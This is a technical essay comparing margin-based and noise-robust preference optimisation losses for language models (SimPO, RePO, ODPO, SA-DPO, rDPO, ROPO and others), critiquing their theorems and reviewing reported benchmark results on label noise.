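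SimPO recommends a reward scale β between 2 and 2.5 and a target margin γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Dividing γ by β gives a margin between 0.2 and 0.75 on ℓ, the difference in average log-probability per token between the preferred and rejected responses. This margin is large over a whole response. If both responses have 200 tokens, ℓ = 0.4 makes the preferred one e⁸⁰ times as likely as the other.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. It was 21.5% for SimPO, 15.1% for DPO, 11.8% for IPO and 10.9% for SLiC-HF when training started from a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on public chat data. With an instruction-tuned Mistral model, it was 32.1% for SimPO, 26.8% for DPO, 20.3% for IPO and 24.1% for SLiC-HF.

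SimPO also changes the score and drops the reference model, so these gaps do not show how much the margin alone helps. Meng and colleagues report that as the margin γ grew, response quality first improved and then declined.

### Margins for individual pairs

A fixed γ ignores how much better the preferred response is. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) introduced ODPO, which keeps DPO's log-ratio difference h and subtracts a margin that depends on the pair. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* writes the method as

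ODPO loss = −log σ(βh − γ), with γ = α · g(s⁺ − s⁻),

where s⁺ and s⁻ are quality scores for the two responses, g is an increasing function and α sets the overall size. With α = 0 this is DPO. If g leaves the gap unchanged and α is 0.5, a summary rated 7 must beat one rated 3 by 2, but one rated 6 by only 0.5. In a summarisation experiment with human ratings as scores, ODPO on average beat human-written summaries more often than DPO did. *Margin Adaptive DPO* also derives a gap for each pair, from a reward model that it trains first and then freezes, but uses the gap to weight the DPO loss and leaves the target alone.

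*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) puts SimPO and ODPO into one formula, a logistic loss on a score difference minus a margin. DPO fits it too. If the score is β times the policy's own log-probability, the reference model's contribution becomes the margin:

γ = β(log π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x)).

This margin is negative when the reference model favours the rejected response, so a policy that also favours the rejected response can have a low loss, as under IPO. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) makes this objection and describes DPO as a smooth hinge loss centred on the reference model's difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses.

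Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, object that the reference model sets the margin without regard to what the policy still has to learn. At the start of DPO training, every pair is exactly at its margin and gets a weight of 0.5, whether or not the policy ranks it correctly. SimPO's margin is always positive, but because it is fixed, training keeps widening the gap between responses that the policy already ranks correctly. AMaPO modifies SimPO by setting each pair's margin according to the policy's current ranking. Misranked pairs get a large margin, and correctly ranked pairs get a margin of zero. Normalisation and exponential scaling widen the contrast.

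The margin can add only a little to the gradient on badly misranked pairs, but it adds much more on pairs that the policy narrowly misranks. The logistic gradient has size σ(γ − u). At u = −3, a margin of γ = 1 raises it from 0.95 to 0.98, while at u = −0.2 the same margin raises it from 0.55 to 0.77.

ODPO and AMaPO therefore treat mislabelled pairs differently. ODPO gives a pair a small margin if the two responses are close in quality, which limits the harm from a wrong label. AMaPO gives a pair a larger margin when the policy disagrees with the label, although the disagreement is as likely to come from a bad label as from a bad policy. Deng and colleagues report better ranking accuracy and downstream results for AMaPO than for earlier methods. But ranking accuracy measures agreement with the labels, so where labels are wrong, higher accuracy can mean that the policy has learned the errors.

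### RePO: from the logistic loss to the hinge

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, replaced SimPO's logistic loss with a hinge:

RePO loss = max(0, γ − ℓ).

This leaves one setting to tune, while SimPO has two. Unlike the SLiC-HF hinge, the loss averages over tokens and has no cross-entropy term. To relate the loss to SimPO's, Wu and colleagues write SimPO's as −log σ(β(ℓ − γ)), so that γ is a margin on ℓ in both methods.

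SimPO weights each pair by σ(β(γ − ℓ)), which changes more steeply around the margin γ when β is larger. With γ = 0.4 and β = 2, a pair at ℓ = 0.2 has a weight of 0.60 and a pair at ℓ = 0.6 has a weight of 0.40. With β = 10, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. As β goes to infinity, the weights approach those of the hinge loss, which are 1 for pairs below the margin and 0 for pairs above it.

The published lemma that SimPO's gradient converges to RePO's is not strictly true, because SimPO's gradient also contains a factor of β, which grows without limit. The proof relies on Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients, to remove this factor. Dividing SimPO's loss by β removes it more simply, and the resulting loss never differs from the hinge by more than log 2 / β, or 0.07 at β = 10.

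Wu and colleagues trained SimPO with a fixed γ and β at 1, 3, 5 and 10. Results improved as β increased, then levelled off near RePO's, which is consistent with the large-β limit. The smooth part of SimPO's loss therefore seems to add little on these data.

A hinge also drops pairs from training once they pass the margin. In a 467-step run with γ = 0.4, the share of pairs beyond the margin rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400. Wu and colleagues call this data filtering and summarise it as "Less data, better alignment". But because the filter drops pairs the policy has learned and keeps those whose labels it contradicts, mislabelled pairs can become a larger share of the training data. If 10% of all labels were wrong and none of those pairs had reached the margin, mislabelled pairs would make up 24% of those still in training at step 400.

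### Results and the choice of margin

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The two Llama 3 columns have the same starting model, but different reward models labeled their training pairs.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, stronger labeller | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.0% | 24.0% | 19.0% | 48.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9% | 33.9% | 24.1% | 65.1% |
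| IPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 22.3% | 62.6% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 48.2% | 20.3% | 70.4% |
| SimPO | 43.8% | 55.6% | 30.2% | 72.4% |
| RePO | 46.7% | 57.7% | 30.4% | 73.6% |

RePO leads SimPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points. With 805 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, although comparing methods on the same questions is somewhat more precise. The two hinge methods differ by far more, 6 to 24 points. How a method scores a response and what it adds to the loss therefore matter more here than whether it uses a hinge or a logistic curve.

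Wu and colleagues also tested RePO++, a variant of RePO that keeps the logistic weights below the margin and sets them to zero above it. They applied both versions to SimPO's score and to DPO's, with Llama 3 and with Gemma 2. All eight runs beat the original SimPO or DPO by 0.5 to 3.4 points, but RePO's hinge and RePO++'s logistic weights each did better in two of the four comparisons. The benefit therefore appears to come from giving no weight to pairs above the margin, rather than from how pairs below it are weighted.

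Results depended heavily on the target margin γ. Among values from 0 to 1, those between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best, which falls within the range that SimPO's recommended settings imply. For Gemma 2, the raw win rate peaked at 0.6 and dropped sharply at 0.8. The average ℓ over the training pairs kept rising with γ even as the answers got worse, so separating the pairs further stopped being useful. Wu and colleagues also found that lowering γ steadily from 1.0 to 0.2 during training improved results.

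The paper describes γ = 0 as applying no preference optimisation, but the loss max(0, −ℓ) still corrects misranked pairs until they tie. The low win rate at γ = 0 is therefore evidence that a hinge needs a positive margin in practice, as the theory of divided votes predicts.

None of this tests how the hinge loss handles human disagreement, because a reward model labelled the pairs. Following SimPO's procedure, the starting model generated five responses to each prompt, and the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the pair. These labels contain no split votes, and pairing the extremes avoids most close calls. The reward model's mistakes follow patterns that a policy can learn.

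### Is the hinge the best convex stand-in for ranking error?

To explain RePO's results, Wu and colleagues prove that the hinge is the convex envelope of the 0-1 ranking error, the highest convex function that never exceeds it. They conclude that minimising the hinge is equivalent to minimising the ranking error, and that the logistic loss lacks this property.

The theorem holds for score differences u between two fixed limits, −a and b. On that range, the envelope is max(0, −u) / a, which falls in a straight line from 1 at u = −a to 0 at u = 0 and stays at zero from there on. But average log-probabilities have no lower limit. A convex function that stays below 1 on the whole number line must be constant, so without the limit −a the envelope is zero everywhere and provides no gradient for training. Likewise, max(0, −u) / a shrinks to zero as a grows.

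The theorem also concerns a hinge with no margin, the version that did badly. With a margin of γ = 0.4, RePO's loss at u = 0.2 is 0.2, while the ranking error there is zero. RePO's loss can therefore exceed the ranking error on correctly ranked pairs, which is the reason Wu and colleagues give for rejecting the logistic loss.

The claimed equivalence also relies on counting ties as correct. A model that gives every response the same score then makes no errors and has zero margin-free hinge loss, so this useless solution minimizes both objectives. A margin would rule it out, but the theorem does not include one.

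### When both responses become less likely

A margin constrains only the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, so a policy can meet it while making the preferred response less likely. For example, if both averages start at −1.0, training might lower the preferred response's to −1.5 and the other's to −2.0. The difference ℓ is then 0.5, which meets a margin of 0.4, but a preferred response of 100 tokens has become e⁵⁰ times less likely.

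*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studies likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses lose probability during training, and shows that this probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning. When a model was trained to refuse unsafe prompts, the effect made it less safe.

A toy model shows how training on a preference between two refusals can make compliance more likely. The model has one adjustable weight, on firmness, and is initially equally likely to give each of three responses: "I won't help" (firmness 1), "I can't help" (0) and "Here's how" (−1). Annotators prefer "I can't help" to "I won't help", so training lowers the weight on firmness, which also raises the probability of "Here's how".

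| Margin γ, once met | "I can't help" (preferred) | "I won't help" (rejected) | "Here's how" (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| 1 | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% | 95% |

The hinge loss stops widening the gap between two responses once it reaches the margin, which limits the damage, while the logistic loss would keep widening it. But a large fixed margin is harmful when the responses are two refusals that differ only in a feature that matters more elsewhere. According to *Unintentional Unalignment*, displacement arises when the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses are similar. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses from the data prevented the loss of safety. SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term is another safeguard, which SimPO and RePO lack.

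### Is a margin necessary?

Mohri and Zhong claim to prove that training without a margin cannot guarantee a good ranking. Classical consistency results assume that a model can produce any scores. Mohri and Zhong instead consider a restricted class of models, such as a single network with every possible setting of its weights, and ask whether a model with a loss close to the best in the class must also have a ranking error close to the best.

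Their negative result can be shown with one pair of responses. Everyone prefers A to B, but the two are so similar that no model in the class can score them more than 0.01 apart. A model that ties them has a logistic loss of 0.693, while the best model in the class has 0.688. The tied model's excess loss is therefore only 0.005, yet its ranking error is 100% because ties count as errors. If the class has other pairs with even tighter limits, the excess loss can be arbitrarily small. So no bound that depends only on the excess loss can be informative.

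The proof assumes that for any positive number, however small, there is a pair that no model in the class can separate by more than that number. This is plausible for networks with bounded weights. It fails if a model can scale up all its scores without limit, because any model that ranks a pair correctly could then separate it as widely as needed. Mohri and Zhong later rely on this scaling to argue that language models can reach any margin, so no single class of models can satisfy both assumptions. Mohri and Zhong also prove that the plain DPO loss is consistent for a finite set of pairs with certain, compatible labels, provided the model can scale its scores.

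A margin does not fix the one-pair example either. With a hinge loss and γ = 1, the tied model has a loss of 1 and the best model has a loss of 0.99. The losses are still almost equal, and the ranking error is still 100%.

### The bound with a margin

The positive result concerns a shifted loss f(u − γ), where f never increases. Let R be a model's ranking error and L its average shifted loss. Let R* and L* be the averages of the lowest values that the class can reach on each pair separately. Then

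R − R* ≤ (L − L*) / f(−γ) + A, with A = L* / f(−γ) − R*.

Mohri and Zhong call A the approximation gap. In the one-pair example with the hinge, the gap is 0.99, and the bound holds only because the gap is so large.

Substituting A cancels both starred terms and leaves R ≤ L / f(−γ). This is the old argument from ranking support vector machines: every misordered pair has a loss of at least f(−γ), so the average loss limits how many pairs can be misordered. The argument also works for the logistic loss without a margin, where f(0) is log 2 and R is therefore at most 1.44 times L. Comparing the negative and positive theorems does not show that a margin is necessary, because the negative theorem rules out bounds without an approximation gap, and the positive theorem's bound includes one.

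Mohri and Zhong prove a bound without a gap, but it requires every model in the class to separate every pair of responses by at least γ on every prompt. They acknowledge that a continuous model cannot do this if its preference between two responses ever reverses as the prompt changes, because the difference would have to pass through zero.

The size of the gap therefore decides what the guarantee is worth. Mohri and Zhong show that it vanishes when the model can scale its scores and can rank every pair without error. Human comparisons don't allow that. Take the hinge max(0, γ − u) and a pair on which 70% of annotators prefer A:

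- The best u is γ, where the votes for A cost nothing and the votes for B cost 2γ each, so L* is 0.3 × 2γ = 0.6γ.
- Dividing by f(−γ) = γ gives 0.6.
- The best possible ranking error is 0.3, since 30% of the votes contradict any correct ranking.

For a pair on which 70% of annotators agree, the lowest possible loss is 0.6 and the lowest possible error is 0.3. The gap between them is 0.3 whatever the margin, and in general it equals the minority's share of the vote. Ranking such a pair the wrong way raises the error by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, so a model could misrank three quarters of a dataset of these pairs at the lowest possible loss without violating the bound. If the majority is two thirds or less, it could misrank all of them. With unanimous annotators and 10% random label flips, the gap is 0.1.

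For the logistic loss on the 70% pair, the gap falls from 0.58 without a margin to 0.54 with γ = 1 and 0.45 with γ = 3, and approaches 0.3 as γ grows. A margin therefore tightens the bound. But a weak bound is not evidence of a bad loss, because the logistic loss ranks this pair correctly with any of these margins if the model can choose u freely.

### Ranking losses by their tails

Mohri and Zhong also compare losses for models that cannot reach the margin. If u cannot exceed K and γ is larger than K, even a perfect ranking leaves a gap of f(K − γ) / f(−γ). Losses that rise steeply for misranked pairs make this ratio small, so Mohri and Zhong rank the cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − u)³, above the squared losses, and the squared losses above the logistic loss. For bounded losses such as the sigmoid, which limit the damage from wrong labels, the ratio approaches 1 as γ grows.

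This order reverses when votes are divided. The table uses a shift of γ = 2, so the hinge losses, which already have a margin of 1, have a total margin of 3.

| Loss | Gap, certain labels and u at most 1 | Gap, 70% vote and no limit on u |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic hinge | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Squared hinge | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Logistic | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Hinge | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Sigmoid | 0.83 | 0.04 |

The first column also depends on setting a target margin larger than the model can reach. Without the shift, the hinge losses are zero at u = 1 and their gaps disappear. Steep losses are also risky when labels are incorrect. At u = −5, the cubic hinge with a margin of 1 has a gradient of −108, compared with −12 for the squared loss and −1 for the hinge.

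Mohri and Zhong tested the ranking on HH-RLHF with small adapters, which limit how much of the network can change during training. The logistic loss reached a ranking accuracy of 71.6%, IPO 94.5% and the cubic hinge 99.7%. They don't say whether these were training pairs or held-out ones. Annotators disagree too often for 99.7% to be believable on new comparisons, and a reward model in an earlier study contradicted a quarter of the labels in this dataset. The model trained with the cubic hinge more likely fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones.

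IPO only partly fits the theory, because the margin-shifted theorem assumes that f never increases, and IPO's squared loss (u − γ)² rises once u exceeds γ. The inequality R ≤ L / γ² still holds, since it requires only that every misranked pair has a loss of at least γ². However, the proof that the gap vanishes fails, because it scales up the scores without limit, which makes the squared loss grow. The bound can also be loose. For example, if A is always preferred to B, B to C, and A to C, a hinge loss can reach zero, but the lowest average squared loss is γ² / 9 because the three score differences cannot all equal γ. The bound then allows an error of about 11%, even though the ranking is perfect.

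### Margins scaled by meaning

Mohri and Zhong accept that a uniform margin is a blunt tool, because it forces a model to invent differences between near-synonyms. Their method, SA-DPO, scales the margin by how much two responses differ in meaning, much as route planning scaled it by the cost of a mistake:

SA-DPO loss = −log σ(βh − τΔ),

where Δ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning. With τ = 3.4, a pair at distance 0.05 has a margin of 0.17 and a pair at 0.4 has 1.36. The accompanying theorem divides each pair's loss by f(−τΔ), a weight that the SA-DPO loss leaves out.

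Distance in meaning does not reliably measure the strength of a preference. A correct calculation and one with a wrong digit are nearly identical as text, yet the preference between them should be strong. A short answer and a long one may be far apart even when annotators split evenly between them, and SA-DPO then sets a large margin despite the even split. Small margins on similar pairs should still reduce likelihood displacement, as in the example of the two refusals. Mohri and Zhong also suggest using a reward model's score gap for Δ, which would make the method a form of ODPO.

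Mohri and Zhong's first experiment used 100 pairs of near-identical responses. DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17, while SA-DPO reached 0.003. Mohri and Zhong say DPO failed because it learned a nonexistent preference to satisfy a margin. But DPO has no added margin to relax, so SA-DPO always pushes the responses apart at least as hard at the same h. The reported score differences confirm this. SA-DPO separated the near-identical responses by about 6.3, compared with 1.7 for DPO, although it was designed to do the opposite.

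The larger experiments used Llama 3 8B, trained on 20,000 AI-labeled pairs from UltraFeedback, and Qwen2.5 7B, trained on a public mixture called DPO-Mix-7k. The table gives ranking accuracy on test pairs, averaged over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, more distinct half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, more similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
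| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, more distinct half | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, more similar half | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO did best throughout, with its largest lead on the most ambiguous pairs. SimPO beat DPO by six points on those pairs, even though it uses a uniform margin, which should do the most harm there. SimPO also scores responses differently from DPO, so the margin may not be the reason.

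SimPO was probably at a disadvantage as well, because Mohri and Zhong tuned its γ but fixed β at 1. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5, and Wu and colleagues saw results improve as β increased from 1. For generated text, Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO only with DPO. SA-DPO won 58.5% of 200 comparisons, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the judge was again a model trained to predict preferences.

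Mohri and Zhong also recommend setting the margin γ as high as stable training allows, because language models can produce very large scores. This conflicts with the earlier experiments, where SimPO and RePO both produced worse answers when γ was too large, even though RePO's training pairs were further apart. The theory bounds errors in ranking given pairs, whereas those experiments measured the quality of new text.

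## Tests and corrections for mislabelled preferences, 2024 to 2026

Suppose everyone prefers response A to response B, but 20% of the votes on the pair are flipped. With unlimited votes, the best u under the logistic loss falls from infinity to log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39. Under the squared loss with γ = 1, it falls from 1 to 0.6. Under the hinge loss it stays at 1, so the hinge loss needs no correction on a free pair like this. Since 2024, several groups have tried to make DPO similarly tolerant of flipped labels, either by correcting its loss for the flip rate or by limiting the influence of suspicious labels.

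### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It treats each recorded label as right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) f(u) + ε f(−u),

where f is the logistic loss. A single label then has a finite optimum at u = log((1 − ε) / ε), or 1.39 for ε = 20%. Above that point training pushes u back down, as the squared loss does, but with a force that never exceeds ε.

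Smoothing prevents one label from driving u to infinity, but it doesn't undo the flips. In the example, 80% of the recorded votes favour A, and smoothing with ε = 20% turns this into 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The best u falls again, from 1.39 to 0.75.

### An unbiased correction

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) f(u) − ε f(−u)] / (1 − 2ε).

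The correction works because its average over the label flips equals the loss on the clean label. A correct label occurs with probability 1 − ε and makes the numerator (1 − ε) f(u) − ε f(−u). A flipped label occurs with probability ε and makes it (1 − ε) f(−u) − ε f(u). Weighted by these probabilities, the f(−u) terms cancel and the f(u) terms add up to ((1 − ε)² − ε²) f(u) = (1 − 2ε) f(u). Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves f(u), the clean loss. The argument doesn't depend on the logistic loss, so the same formula corrects any f.

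The table shows the best u for the unanimous pair with unlimited votes and γ = 1.

| Loss | Clean labels | 20% flips | 20% flips, smoothed | 20% flips, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | infinite | 1.39 | 0.75 | infinite |
| Hinge | 1 (or anything larger) | 1 | 1 | 1 (or anything larger) |
| Squared | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1 |

The correction holds only on average. rDPO adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to the weight DPO gives each pair, where ε is the flip rate. The addition is 0.33 when ε is 20% and 2 when it is 40%. Flipped labels get the same addition, so each one pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than it would under DPO. The method relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones.

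Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a guarantee for policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on d features. After n comparisons, the error in the learned parameters is of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε). To be as accurate as DPO on clean labels, rDPO therefore needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a known ε that is the same for every pair, and scores within fixed limits. The guarantee weakens as those limits widen, and for neural networks the error bound contains a term that more data does not remove.

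There is an older alternative, the likelihood of the recorded label when flips are possible:

−log((1 − ε) σ(u) + ε σ(−u)).

Christiano and colleagues used this in 2017 with ε = 5%. Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because its average over the flips differs from the clean DPO loss, and they did not include it in their experiments. With unlimited votes, however, its minimum is still where σ(u) equals the true η.

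### What the correction does to each loss

For the squared loss, the correction only moves the target. Expanding the squares and collecting terms gives, apart from a constant,

(u − γ / (1 − 2ε))².

With γ = 1, the corrected target is 1 / (1 − 2ε), or 1.67 at 20% flips. The flips then shrink the best u to 60% of that target, which brings it back to 1. In IPO, where γ = 1/(2τ), this correction is the same as multiplying τ by 1 − 2ε. Anyone who tunes τ is therefore already searching over it, even without knowing the flip rate.

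The hinge and logistic losses change more. When u is large and positive, f(u) is close to zero and only the subtracted term remains, so the corrected loss of a single pair falls roughly as −εu / (1 − 2ε), without limit. At 20% flips, the corrected hinge has a slope of −1.67 between −γ and γ, and −0.33 beyond the margin, where the ordinary hinge is flat. Pairs beyond the margin therefore keep affecting training. The corrected logistic loss stays convex, but the corrected hinge does not, because its slope steepens from −1.33 to −1.67 as u rises past −γ.

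With enough votes on a pair, the upward slopes from flipped labels balance the downward slopes from correct ones, but with few votes they may not. If a share p of the recorded votes favours A, the corrected loss behaves as if the true share were (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε). This exceeds 100% whenever p is above 1 − ε, and the loss then has no minimum. If ten people judge the unanimous pair and each vote has a 20% chance of being flipped, this happens when at least nine recorded votes favour A, which has a probability of 38%.

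With one label per pair, as in most preference data, this happens on every pair, and in the wrong direction when the label is flipped. The ordinary logistic loss also keeps falling as u grows on such pairs, but its gradient shrinks towards zero, while the corrected hinge's gradient never falls below ε / (1 − 2ε) in magnitude. Correcting the hinge for flips makes its average unbiased but removes the stopping point at γ that distinguishes it from the logistic loss. A pair whose u can vary independently gains nothing from this correction, so any benefit must come from models that share parameters across pairs, where flips can change the ranking. These models then need pooling of similar pairs, early stopping or bounded scores to keep u finite.

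At high flip rates, the corrected logistic loss becomes almost a straight line. At 40% flips, the size of its gradient is between 2 and 3 at every u, so rDPO is close to the unhinged loss.

### Losses that let go of contradicted labels

DPO gives the most weight to pairs on which the policy and the label disagree most. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, object that these labels are also the most likely to be wrong. Their loss adds a bounded term to the logistic loss:

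ROPO loss = 4α / (1 + α)² · [log(1 + exp(−u)) + α / (1 + exp(u))].

The second term is the sigmoid loss, which has α = 14 times the weight of the first term in the main experiments. The factor in front keeps the largest gradient at 1. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues drop the logistic term in their method, SymPO, and apply a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid or the ramp directly to βh.

The table gives the force with which one recorded label pushes u up. At u = −5, the model firmly contradicts the label.

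| Loss | u = −5 | u = 0 | u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| cDPO, ε = 20% | 0.79 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| rDPO, ε = 20% | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Likelihood with 20% flips | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Hinge, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrected hinge, γ = 1, ε = 20% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Ramp, γ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

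Under the sigmoid and ramp losses, a label that the model firmly contradicts has almost no influence on training. ROPO only reduces the label's influence, because its logistic term makes the gradient level off at 4α / (1 + α)², or about a quarter of the maximum.

Liang and colleagues prove that random flips at any rate below 50% leave the optimum unchanged, but only for the sigmoid term on its own. For a 51% majority, the average sigmoid loss keeps falling as u rises, so the best u is infinite, whereas the hinge loss would stop falling at the margin. The logistic term makes the optimum finite, and Liang and colleagues keep it partly because a softer optimum might protect minority views. The optimum is still far from the vote share, since at α = 14 a 70% majority gives a best u of 3.0, which corresponds to 95% under Bradley-Terry.

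Nishimori and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a symmetric loss on flipped labels earns a higher true reward on average than the reference model. They do not say how much higher, and the proof assumes unlimited data and errors that do not depend on the responses. They extend the result to one-sided errors by arguing that these are equivalent to uniform flips at the average rate, because swapping the two responses reverses both the label and the sign of u.

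The extension is sound when the order of the responses is unrelated to their content, as with an annotator who favours whichever answer comes first. It does not cover the paper's own example, an annotator who favours answers from GPT-4 over those from an older model, because all the errors then fall on pairs in which the older model's answer is better. If 40% of the labels on those pairs are wrong, a symmetric loss gives those pairs a fifth of the weight of the others, since 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the annotator always picks GPT-4's answer, the loss trains the model to rank those pairs the wrong way round.

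Tolerating mislabelled pairs also makes optimisation harder, because these non-convex losses give less weight to labels the model contradicts, even when those labels are correct. At u = −3, the sigmoid loss's gradient is 18% of its initial size, and the ramp loss's is zero. This is less of a problem in direct training, because every pair starts at h = 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. A correctly labelled pair ends up with little or no gradient only if early training on other pairs pushes its h far enough below zero.

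### Experiments that change only the loss

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. To start with clean labels, they kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, then flipped 40% of the labels. The table shows the mean reward of new reviews, where 1 is the best score.

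| Loss | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO), clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The hinge loss did slightly better than the logistic loss and clearly better than the squared loss, but only rDPO matched training on clean labels. Smoothing made DPO worse, but it helped when Chowdhury and colleagues trained a reward model on the flipped labels and then used reinforcement learning. In that setup, the mean reward was 0.78 with the plain logistic loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the correction. The task is unusually easy because all the pairs reflect the same preference, for positive sentiment. A correction that works on average does best when thousands of labels bear on a single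 question, as they do here.

Nishimori and colleagues compared the hinge and logistic losses more directly. They paired images of handwritten digits, generated labels from a Bradley-Terry model in which the digit determines the reward, and trained a small network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes. The table shows how often the trained network scored the larger digit higher, averaged over five runs.

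| Flipped labels | Hinge | Logistic | Ramp | Sigmoid | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 89.8% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 77.7% |
| 10% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 73.9% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 74.0% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 66.2% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 70.0% |
| 40% | 57.6% | 58.3% | 70.8% | 68.8% | 61.6% |

The hinge and logistic losses never differ by more than 0.7 points. The hinge's stability on a free pair did not carry over to a network with one label per pair, which can memorise flipped labels under either loss. The ramp loss is the same hinge with a cap, and the cap adds 13 points when 40% of labels are flipped. So it helped here to stop fitting pairs whose labels the model contradicted, but not to stop fitting pairs beyond the margin. The unhinged loss's score fell the least between no flips and 40% flips, but it started 12 points behind, much as it did on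 one of van Rooyen and colleagues' datasets.

The advantage of bounded losses was smaller on language models. Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and, separately, 20,000 from UltraFeedback, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the fine-tuned models' answers with reference answers. They gave rDPO the true flip rate and used ROPO's loss without its other components.

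| Loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 80.8% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| ROPO, loss only | 86.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 85.1% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
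| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

The correction that had worked perfectly on film reviews made no difference here, even with the right ε. With 40% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback, but it already led by 1.3 and 3.0 points before any were flipped. That initial lead might come from errors in the original labels, or from using β = 0.1 for every loss, since Tang and colleagues found that different losses need different values. The ten random seeds behind each result varied the generated answers but not the training, so the significance tests don't cover variation between training runs.

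Liang and colleagues compared the logistic loss (DPO) and the squared loss (IPO) on larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, with three datasets each. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate of DPO by 10.0 points on average and that of IPO by 7.3, but each had the higher win rate in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. The drops varied widely. On TL;DR summaries, Llama 2's win rate fell 21.6 points with DPO and 2.6 with IPO, while Mistral's fell 13.4 with DPO and 16.8 with IPO. rDPO beat DPO in all six combinations at 40% flips, by 3.7 points on average, but trailed it in all six without added flips. Smoothing was unreliable. With Mistral on UltraFeedback at 40% flips, cDPO won 58.9% of comparisons, while DPO won 82.7%.

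They also tested their own loss without the rest of their method, on Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback. Its win rates were 89.2%, 87.6% and 86.3% with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped, compared with 90.6%, 86.2% and 82.7% for DPO. The bounded term lowered the win rate by 1.4 points on the original labels and raised it by 3.6 points at 40%.

### Filtering and learned weights

The full ROPO method also alternates between training the policy and discarding suspicious pairs, which are the 20% with the highest loss. To retain their prompts, it samples new responses from the policy, pairs each with one of the original responses, labels the original as preferred, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss.

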